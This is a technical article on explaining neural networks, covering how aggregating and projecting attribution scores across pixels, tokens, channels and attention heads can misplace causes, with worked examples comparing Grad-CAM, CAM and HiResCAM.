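# When the unit of an explanation does not match the unit of computation in a neural network

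## Where a network computes and what an explanation talks about

Methods for explaining a neural network assign importance or meaning to units such as pixels, words, neurons or circuits, but the network itself may compute with units of another kind. For example, when an image recognition network labels a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels "dog", a standard explanation is a heatmap that colours each of the 50,176 pixels to show how much that pixel contributed to the answer. Software produces this heatmap by stretching a 7 by 7 grid of 49 numbers to the size of the photograph.

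*FeatUp* (2024), a paper on recovering lost detail, notes that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reduces a 224-by-224 image to a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell of that grid holds 2,048 values, or 100,352 in total. A heatmap method such as Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) merges these values into one score per cell, and the display then spreads the 49 scores over 50,176 pixels. Merging many scores into one, by a sum, average, norm or maximum, is called *aggregation*, and it loses detail. Carrying scores over from one set of units to another is called *projection* (linear algebra has a stricter use of the word). Projecting scores onto a finer grid makes them look more detailed than they are.

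### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products to get one number. It usually then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The resulting grid of numbers is called a *feature map*, and the numbers in it are *activations*. Each filter has its own output *channel*, so a layer with 2,048 filters produces a stack of 2,048 feature maps. The next layer applies its filters to that stack instead of to pixels. Some layers move their filters two steps at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid, and five halvings reduce a width of 224 to 7.

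The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of input pixels that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has a filter of width $k_l$ and a step (the *stride*) of $s_l$:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In a network of three layers with filters 3 wide and a stride of 2, each output cell depends on a window 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels wide, but neighbouring cells are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pixels apart. If a heatmap paints each cell onto its own patch of 8 by 8 pixels, the patch covers only 64 of the 225 pixels that fed the cell. The gap is much wider in ResNet-50, for which the documentation of one software library lists a receptive field of 483 pixels and a total stride of 32. Even a corner cell's window reaches past the far side of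 a 224-pixel photograph, so any of the 49 cells can in principle depend on any pixel.

In practice, pixels near the middle of the window influence the cell more than those at its edge, because they reach it along many more paths through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full window grows in proportion to the number of layers. Mapping a cell onto its own patch is therefore a reasonable guess about where most of its input came from, but it can be wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes worst cases in which the stretched map assigns no importance to the pixel responsible for the prediction.

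### From tokens to a residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no shrinking grid, but material moves around inside them too. The model cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters at a numbered slot, its *position*. Every position starts out with a vector, a long list of numbers encoding the token there. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running total at a position is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step that real models include):

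$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the starting vectors, and the other two terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added.

*Attention heads* are the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over positions in the text, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. They move information from the first layer onward, so the vector at "bank" may soon contain information about "river". An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the stream.

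### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

A *neuron* is a single number in one of these lists, or in a convolutional network usually a single channel. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that neurons come with the network, but researchers generally have to find the weights that define a direction, often by training an additional model. A *dictionary feature* is a direction learned by such a model, typically a sparse autoencoder. Researchers look for these features because networks seem to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, and they hope each feature carries one meaning. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that is said to produce some behaviour, such as the attention heads a language model uses to identify the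 indirect object of a clause.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word "feature" is used for individual neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's activations to the memory of a running program. Someone reverse engineering the program has to work out how the memory divides into variables before they can make much sense of the instructions, and a network doesn't come with variable names. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis built on the wrong basic units is "doomed". It proposes a unit formed by multiplying a vector for a thing by a vector for the role that thing plays, rather than a neuron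 or a simple direction.

There is no settled list of meaningful units, but a *unit of computation* can be defined more narrowly as a variable that the network's own operations read and write, such as one cell of a feature map or the vector at one position. Whether a single neuron qualifies depends on where it is in the network. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units there. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out the individual coordinates, and one could rotate the whole space (adjusting the weights to match) without changing the computation. A *unit of explanation* is the kind of thing an explanation assigns importance or meaning to.

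### Putting a number on a unit

An *attribution* is a score for how much a unit contributed to a given output. The attributions that take the least compute use the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when the unit changes slightly. Suppose the output is $y = 2a + 5b$, with $a = 10$ and $b = 1$. The gradients are 2 and 5, so $b$ matters more by gradient alone. *Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the unit's value, which gives 20 for $a$ and 5 for $b$. These are the terms that add up to $y = 25$. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) uses simple regression in the same way to explain what such a product means.

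*Ablation* removes or neutralises a unit and records how the output changes. Setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ by 20, which matches gradient times input. The two methods can disagree when the function is nonlinear. Suppose $y$ is the smaller of $a$ and 1, and $a$ is 10. A small change in $a$ does not change $y$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, but setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ from 1 to 0.

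*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run of the network with the one from another run. One could run a language model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copy the output of a single attention head from the Italian run into the French one, and see how far "Paris" gives way to "Rome". Mueller and colleagues bring ablation and patching under one formula, the *indirect effect* of a unit $z$ on some measure $m$ of the output:

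$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

The value $z_1$ is the unit's value in a normal run on input $x$, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the unit to $z_2$ instead. In ablation, $z_2$ is usually zero or the unit's average over many inputs, while in patching it is the unit's value on another input. Computing a gradient doesn't involve setting the unit to a new value, so Mueller and colleagues treat gradients as local approximations to a causal effect.

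### Three grains in one explanation

All of these methods require a choice of unit, and most explanations involve more than one. The network computes with one unit, the method measures at another, and the reader may receive the result in a third. The table shows a typical version of each of four common explanations, though some variants have fewer gaps between these units.

| Explanation | Computing unit | Measuring unit | Reporting unit |
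|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel heatmap | One cell in one channel (100,352 in the ResNet-50 case) | One cell with all channels merged (49) | One pixel (50,176) |
| Word score | The vector at one position, updated at every layer | The starting vector of one token, with its coordinates summed | One word, which may span several tokens |
| Neuron label | One neuron's activation at one cell or position | That activation per pixel, per token or per whole input, over a sample of inputs | A phrase describing the neuron in general |
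| Circuit diagram | Individual activations at each position, on one input | The effect of replacing a whole head or layer, averaged over a dataset | A box with a named role, joined to others by arrows |

The neuron label is the least obvious row. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier ways of checking such labels into one framework and finds that they differ in grain, among other things. Some compare the label with the neuron's activation at each pixel or token, and others use one number for the entire input. This choice can affect which wrong labels a check catches. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "goal", and the test material consists of match reports and recipes. With one number per article, "goal" and "football" may score equally well as labels. With one number per token, "goal" scores higher because the neuron doesn't respond to the other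 football words in the reports.

The right repair depends on which two columns disagree. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that ordinary stretching does not reflect which pixels a cell depends on, and spreads each cell's score over a bell-shaped region instead. This addresses the step from measuring to reporting. If merging the channels had already given a cell the wrong score, the method would still spread that wrong score, though over more plausible pixels.

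### False, coarse, or merely unwelcome

*Spurious localization* occurs when an explanation attributes an effect on the output to a unit that did not have that effect. For example, if a heatmap marks a region as having raised the score for "dog" when the region lowered it, the localization is spurious even though the region did affect the score.

Two other things can look like this error. One is a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue. Draelos and Carin recall an image model that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Suppose such a model is given a photo of a horse in a meadow, with the watermark in the lower left corner, and only the watermark raises the score. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is correct, and the fault lies with the model, though the heatmap will strike most people as broken because it misses the horse.

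If the heatmap lights up the entire lower left quarter, grass included, it is accurate but coarse when taken to mean that something there raised the score, and wrong about nearly every pixel when taken to mean that each one did. A smooth picture with a colour for every pixel encourages the second reading, which leads to spurious localization even though the underlying numbers haven't changed. A map can also be too coarse to be useful. In *MalariAI* (2026), a system for classifying parasites in blood smears, the deepest layer reduced each 64-by-64-pixel crop to about 2 by 2 positions, and four regions were too few to separate the parasite's box from the narrow margin around it.

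The third heatmap highlights the horse. It looks the best of the three, but it is a clear case of spurious localization, in which a heatmap highlights places the model did not use. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM can make this error because of how it averages gradients.

A common way to grade heatmaps is to compare them with the outline of the object, but this would rank these three in the wrong order. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) use such scores in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, but acknowledge that people can annotate where the horse is, that there are no annotations for where the model's evidence is, and that a faithful map of a model that relies on context will score badly. For the horse picture, an intervention would show where the evidence is, because covering the watermark lowers the score for "horse" and covering the horse does not.

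## How adding up and spreading scores can move the apparent cause

Suppose a patch of an image has three pixels, and their attributions for "dog" are 5, −1 and 0, which add up to 4. If the software colours the whole patch using that total, all three pixels in the heatmap appear to have raised the score, although one lowered it and another had no effect. The total is correct for the patch, but applying it to each pixel gives a false picture of which pixels raised the score.

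Different sets of scores can give the same result when aggregated. For example, the pixel scores (0, −1, 5) and (2, 2, 0) both sum to 4, so the sum doesn't show which pixel mattered or whether any pixel worked against the output. Norms discard the signs of the scores, so (3, −3) and (3, 3) have the same norm. Statistics that summarise a whole heatmap lose the arrangement of its pixels. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that randomly scrambling a heatmap's pixels doesn't change its entropy or its Gini coefficient, two measures of how concentrated the map is.

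Projecting a score onto finer units requires making up detail. Copying the 4 onto each pixel gives (4, 4, 4), which triples the total, while dividing it equally gives each pixel about 1.33 and preserves the total. Neither method recovers the original scores of (5, −1, 0), because summing them discarded the individual values.

### Sum or norm

In a language model, gradient methods produce one score for every coordinate of a token's starting vector. There may be thousands of coordinates, and the reader wants one score per token. The usual ways to merge them are the sum, the mean (which ranks tokens exactly as the sum does, because all the vectors have the same length) and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Here are two tokens with three coordinates each:

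| Token | Scores by coordinate | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.27 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

B comes first by the sum and A comes first by the norm. To find out how much each token contributed to the output, one needs the sum. Suppose the output is a linear readout, which multiplies each coordinate $k$ of each token $t$ by a fixed weight and adds everything up:

$$y = \sum_t \sum_k w_{t,k}\,x_{t,k}$$

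Gradient times input then gives each coordinate the score $w_{t,k}\,x_{t,k}$. Setting all of A to zero lowers $y$ by 0.5, and setting all of B to zero lowers it by 2.

The norm reflects the size of each coordinate's contribution, regardless of sign. Zeroing only A's first coordinate would lower $y$ by 3, which is more than removing B entirely would. The norm is more useful for detecting large contributions at A that cancel out, but it does not mean that A contributed 4.27 to $y$.

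The norm of these products also depends on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (1, −1) and a token vector of (3, 3), the products are 3 and −3, with a sum of 0 and a norm of 4.24. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change the computation if the weights rotate too. The gradient becomes (0, −1.41) and the vector becomes (4.24, 0), so both products are 0. The norm falls from 4.24 to 0, while the sum stays at 0.

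Something similar happens when gradient times input is computed one step earlier, at the vocabulary. A model can take in a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is zero everywhere except at that token. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that gradient times input then has only one non-zero entry, so any norm of it is that entry's absolute value. By the chain rule, the entry equals the sum of gradient times input over the coordinates of the token's vector. The norm for token A is therefore 0.5 at the vocabulary and 4.27 one step later.

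Real models aren't linear readouts, and their scores can add up to the wrong total. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In theory, the scores sum to the total change in the output. On a linear model, they matched the exact values to within 0.001%. On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, the total was off by a median of 47% even with 200 steps along the path. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed cut this error to 17%. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in the order of their scores beat deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs tested.

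The scores also depend on which output they add up to. Nguyen scored the tokens in the same prompts using three measures of the same predicted token: its logit (the raw value before conversion to a probability), its probability and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62.

### What happened when researchers compared them

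Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the mean with the L2 norm on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, three times each on English data and scored the words with several attribution methods. They then ran two tests, recording how far the predicted probability fell in each. The comprehensiveness test removes the top-ranked words, so a larger fall is better. The sufficiency test keeps only those words, so a smaller fall is better.

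Five of the methods had both a norm and a mean version, and each could explain either the model's top prediction or its loss, which makes ten comparisons. The norm did better in eight of them on comprehensiveness but only five on sufficiency. For Integrated Gradients applied to the loss, the norm was better on comprehensiveness (0.316 against 0.293), but the mean was better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.231 against 0.280). These gaps are small, and removing words produces sentences unlike anything the model saw in training, so the study is weak evidence for either choice.

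To avoid odd sentences, Zaman and Belinkov also checked whether a word and its translation received similar scores. The norm did much better than the mean, with correlations between languages of 0.72 and 0.06 for gradient times input. But the second-highest correlation, 0.70, came from the norm of a layer's activations, which is the same whichever output one wants to explain. Scores can therefore evidently agree across languages without tracking how a word affected the answer.

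The choice between norms and signed products is still open. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses both gradient norms and gradient times input, and *GBC* (2026), a method for tuning systems of several AI agents, lists norms and signed products as alternatives. The two can differ a lot on a given prompt. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows a signed and a norm-based baseline for the prompt "The capital of France is", continued with "known". The norm-based baseline put all of its weight on the start-of-text marker, while the signed one gave every token a weight between 0.08 and 0.22.

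Myana and colleagues ran a larger comparison of keeping and dropping signs, on six image models. Their method also follows a path from a blank image to the real one, and at each step it divides the change in the output among the pixels in shares that are never negative. In a signed variant, each share takes the sign of the pixel's gradient at that step, so a pixel's shares cancel out if its influence keeps flipping along the path. The signed maps overlapped better with the outlines of objects, scoring 0.18 to 0.25 against 0.11 to 0.16, but did worse on every model when the researchers deleted or inserted the highlighted pixels. Cancellation had removed background pixels that the model responded to, so the maps looked better but described the model less accurately.

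Cancellation also happens when researchers average over many texts. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture of a cookie theft. The word "cookies" had a mean attribution of 0.113 towards dementia but a mean absolute attribution of 0.298, so nearly a third of its attribution pointed away from dementia. For "lid", the figures were −0.140 and 0.146, so almost all of its attribution pointed away from dementia. Deletion and insertion tests gave similar overall results whether words were ranked by absolute or positive attribution, and neither ranking made the highlighted words reliable evidence for the prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds up the influence of one model component on another over a whole dataset, and also keeps an unsigned version because signed influences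 may cancel.

### A group is not the sum of its members

So far the parts have at least been additive in principle. Often they aren't. Suppose two inputs $a$ and $b$ are both on. The table shows how far the output falls when ablation switches one or both of them off:

| Output | Ablate $a$ | Ablate $b$ | Sum of the two | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ OR $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ AND $b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
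| $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With OR, either input is enough to produce the effect, so removing one changes nothing, and adding up the single ablations suggests that the pair did nothing. With AND, removing either input eliminates the whole effect, so the sum counts it twice. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found OR, AND and additive patterns among connections inside language models. Cutting two AND connections did about as much damage as cutting one, while cutting a single OR connection did little. For additive connections, the second cut clearly added to the damage from the first.

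The way words combine to produce an answer may also help explain why comprehensiveness, which tests the effect of removing words, and sufficiency, which tests the effect of keeping only those words, disagree. If either of two words is enough for the answer, keeping one passes the sufficiency test, but removing one changes nothing. If the answer needs both, removing one changes the answer, but keeping only one isn't enough to preserve it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that the two kinds of test reveal different structures of evidence in current language models, with compact sufficient evidence in some cases and broadly spread evidence in others.

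Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with part of the problem. A feature's Shapley value is its effect on the output when features are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. For OR, the first input contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. For AND, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each input gets ½ in both cases, and the two halves add up to the correct joint effect of 1, but the values no longer show which gate it was.

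Grouping inputs can also change the scores when an interaction involves inputs both inside and outside a group. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if it sees "New", "York" and "Times" together. Each word has a Shapley value of ⅓, so "New" and "York" sum to ⅔. If we treat "New York" as a single unit, each of the two units gets ½. The score of "Times" rises from ⅓ to ½ even though neither the model nor the text has changed.

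The general rule follows from the way Shapley values divide interactions, which *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) uses to compare group scores with sums. Let $\varepsilon_S$ be the part of the effect that appears only when all the features in a set $S$ are present. Shapley values split it equally among the units involved. For a group $G$, the sum of the members' values and the value of the group as one unit are:

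$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}\,\varepsilon_S \qquad\qquad \phi_G = \sum_{S \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{1}{g(S)}\,\varepsilon_S$$

Here $g(S)$ is the number of groups that contain a feature in $S$. Both formulas count all of an interaction inside one group and half of an interaction between two features in different groups. They can differ when three or more features interact across groups, as in the newspaper example, where the fractions are ⅔ and ½.

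Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. In their simulations with a linear model, the calculations still agreed when pairs of features from different groups were multiplied, but differed when features were correlated. Correlation matters because their version of the method fills in missing features with values expected from the known ones, so each feature carries information about the others. In a second simulation, with curved pairwise interactions, the calculations differed greatly even for independent features. The formulas don't predict this difference, which may be due to sampling error, since the simulation estimated its averages from 1,000 random draws.

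There is still a good case for grouping correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay stable across retraining and put every feature in order. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of them. If income and debt-to-income ratio swap places in the ranking each time a lender retrains its credit model, a single score for the pair leaves out an unreliable difference. The lender should compute that score for the pair as a unit.

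### Words and superpixels

When a word spans several tokens, the method has to combine their scores into one word score. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) takes the sum, *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) takes the mean, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, we can check these rules against a direct calculation. Their method, DePass, fixes the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the actual run and splits every vector into one part per input token, so the scores add up exactly to the logit. DePass can also treat a whole word as one part from the start. The words below come from the prompts "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".

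| Word and scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Word as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia (6.16, 1.27) | 7.43 | 3.72 | 6.16 | 6.38 |
| Darrieux (2.00, 2.69, 1.36) | 6.05 | 2.02 | 2.69 | 4.12 |
| mother (2.09) | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.29 |

"Mother" narrowly outranks "Darrieux" when the scores are averaged, but "Darrieux" scores almost three times as much as "mother" when they are summed. None of the three rules gives the direct score for either of the split words.

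Treating "Catalonia" as one unit lowered its score by about 1.05 compared with the sum of its pieces' scores. The other five words gained roughly 0.2 each, so the total stayed the same to within rounding. The scores probably shifted because DePass gives every part a positive share of each neuron's output, so a word split into two pieces gets two shares. The way the tokenizer splits a word can therefore move credit between words, even in a method whose scores always add up to the right total.

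An exact total can be divided in different ways. Hong and colleagues tried three rules for dividing each neuron's output. When they removed the top-ranked 10% of tokens, the probability of the correct answer fell by 81%, 65% or 59%, depending on the rule.

For longer units such as sentences, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores, but notes that methods based on removing text can remove a whole sentence and measure the effect directly. The choice of scoring method doesn't always matter much. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored the worked examples in a prompt by summing their tokens' scores, by taking the maximum, and by treating each example as a single unit, and found similar results except for gradient times input on one task.

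Superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, raise the same problem in images. Suppose a model recognises a dog if at least one ear is visible. If both ears are in one superpixel, hiding it lowers the score by 1. The heatmap then has the right total, but it colours the fur between the ears as strongly as the ears themselves, even though the fur has no effect on the score. If each ear has its own superpixel, hiding either one alone doesn't change the score, so the heatmap highlights neither ear.

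### Averaging heads and dropping signs

Attention maps usually average over heads, often without comment. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) mention the averaging in a footnote in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. Each head applies its own weights to the tokens it attends to, so equal amounts of attention can have very different effects. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to token P and 0.1 to token Q, and each unit of its attention adds 0.1 to the output. A second head gives 0.1 to P and 0.9 to Q, and each unit adds 2. The average attention is 0.5 for both tokens, but P contributes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 to the output, while Q contributes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.81.

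Taking absolute values also changes what a heatmap shows, though it can look like a formatting choice. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on reducing noise in heatmaps, recommends choosing whether to do it based on the dataset. In pictures of white digits on black, a positive gradient is evidence for the digit, so the sign is useful. In photographs, a ball can produce negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background, so absolute values gave clearer pictures.

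Absolute values also make it impossible to tell support from opposition. If the output is the score for "elephant" minus the score for "snail", swapping the two animals flips the sign of every gradient but doesn't change its absolute value, so both animals get the same map. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) reports this failure when absolute gradients are used to adjust attention maps, and notes that researchers have mostly settled on keeping only the positive gradients. This restores the difference between classes but hides the evidence against each one. Under this rule, token A from earlier would score 3.5, higher than B, even though its net contribution is 0.5.

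### When adding up does no harm

The parts have to be additive, meaning that removing them together changes the output by the sum of what each changes alone. For two tokens and small changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to their vectors, the gap between the joint change in the output and the sum of the separate changes is approximately

$$\Delta_{12} - (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) \approx \delta_1^{\top} H_{12}\,\delta_2$$

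where $H_{12}$ holds the mixed second derivatives, which say how far changing one token alters the effect of changing the other. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a bound of this kind and concludes that adding is accurate when interactions between tokens are small. One can often check this by ablating the whole group once and comparing the result with the sum.

The scores also shouldn't cancel, at least if readers will take a small total to mean that the unit is unimportant. Dividing the absolute value of the sum by the sum of the absolute values shows how much has cancelled. The ratio is 1 for token B, where nothing cancels, and 0.08 for token A. If the question is only about the net effect, as in the linear readout, cancellation is part of the right answer.

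Finally, adding up the parts first works only if the next step uses them all in the same way. If that step multiplies each part $a_i$ by a weight $w_i$, the weights must be equal for $\sum_i w_i a_i$ to be the same as $w \sum_i a_i$. Averaging attention over heads treats every head as equally weighted, and Grad-CAM does the same for grid positions when it averages a channel's gradients over the grid before multiplying. In a linear model, multiplying each part by its own weight before adding gives the exact total.

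## Pixel heatmaps drawn from coarse layers

Grad-CAM can put a cause in the wrong place in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. Averaging a channel's gradients over the grid can give a cell the wrong score, and stretching the grid to the size of the photograph can assign a correct score to the wrong pixels.

### CAM splits a score into cells

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. CAM works on networks that end in two simple steps. *Global average pooling* replaces each channel of the last feature map with its average over the grid, and a *fully connected layer* then takes a weighted sum of those averages to get a score for each class. Let $A_k(p)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at cell $p$, $N$ the number of cells and $w_k$ the channel's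 weight for the class. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

$$y = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_k(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \underbrace{\sum_k w_k A_k(p)}_{\text{CAM}(p)}$$

Swapping the order of the sums gives the second form, in which the class score equals the average of the CAM scores. Each cell therefore gets credit for exactly what it contributed.

Zhou and colleagues enlarge this grid to the size of the image to make a heatmap. They reason that each channel responds to some visual pattern inside its receptive field, so the grid shows where those patterns are. This is a reasonable expectation, but it doesn't follow from the equation, which applies to cells and doesn't identify which pixels within a cell's receptive field mattered.

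The method also requires rebuilding and retraining any network that doesn't end in the layers CAM needs. In most cases, this lowered the classification accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' networks by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM and the averaged gradient

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to work without any rebuilding. It first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. It then averages the gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel:

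$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}$$

Next, it adds up the feature maps using these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$\text{Grad-CAM}(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only the evidence for the class, and because the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the image and rescales the scores to between 0 and 1.

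If the network ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, as ResNets such as ResNet-50 do, the gradient is $w_k/N$ at every cell. Averaging these identical gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM at the last layer gives the same picture as CAM, apart from the ReLU. The standard ResNet-50 heatmap therefore has no averaging error, and any false location in it comes from the stretching.

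Other networks feed the grid directly into a fully connected layer, with a separate weight for each cell. Suppose a network has one channel and two cells, with activations (4, 4) and class weights (1, 0). The score is 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, and all of it comes from the first cell. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and gives each cell 0.5 × 4 = 2. The table adds two other cases, with Grad-CAM scores before rescaling.

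| Activations | Class weights | True contributions | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (4, 4) | (1, −1) | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 4) | (3, −1) | (3, −4) | (1, 4) |

In the first row, the total is right, but half of it is in a cell that the classifier does not use. In the second, two large effects disappear. In the third, the brightest cell is the one that lowered the score. In general, as Draelos and Carin explain, Grad-CAM can only copy or invert the feature map within one channel, so it cannot show that the network uses the same activation differently in different places.

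Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's averaging as a linear-algebra projection that replaces each channel's grid of gradients with the closest flat grid. They compare this with the best approximation in which all channels share one spatial pattern, scaled separately for each channel. Grad-CAM's flat grids also share one pattern, and they prove that these grids can never be closer to the true gradients than the best shared pattern is. On real images, even the best shared pattern captured only 30 to 35% of the gradients' total squared size, so a flat pattern can capture no more than that.

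### HiResCAM and what its proof covers

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$\text{HiResCAM}(p) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}\,A_k(p)$$

The proof that this is correct is short. Suppose one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The score is then

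$$y = \sum_p\sum_k w_k(p)\,A_k(p) + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to $A_k(p)$ is the weight $w_k(p)$, so HiResCAM gives cell $p$ exactly the terms that it adds to the score. In the two-cell example it gives (4, 0).

Draelos and Carin limit this guarantee to the last convolutional layer of networks that end in a single fully connected layer. With several fully connected layers, or at an earlier convolutional layer, the score is no longer a plain sum over cells, and gradient times activation is only an approximation. Draelos and Carin speak of locations in the image, and they consider stretching the map to the size of the image acceptable because convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but the proof covers only the cells of the feature map.

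They compared the two methods on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 modified to avoid global average pooling, since otherwise the maps would have been identical. The distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions of the cells ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0, which follows from the proof. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes gave the impression that the model had used the heart or the body wall to find a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

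### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heatmaps on a network in which they knew some pixels were irrelevant. They started from VGG16, an older image network that ends in three fully connected layers, and removed its last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all the weights connected to the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero. They then trained the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

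The five remaining rows of cells have large receptive fields that extend well down the image. Working backwards through the layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no path to the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

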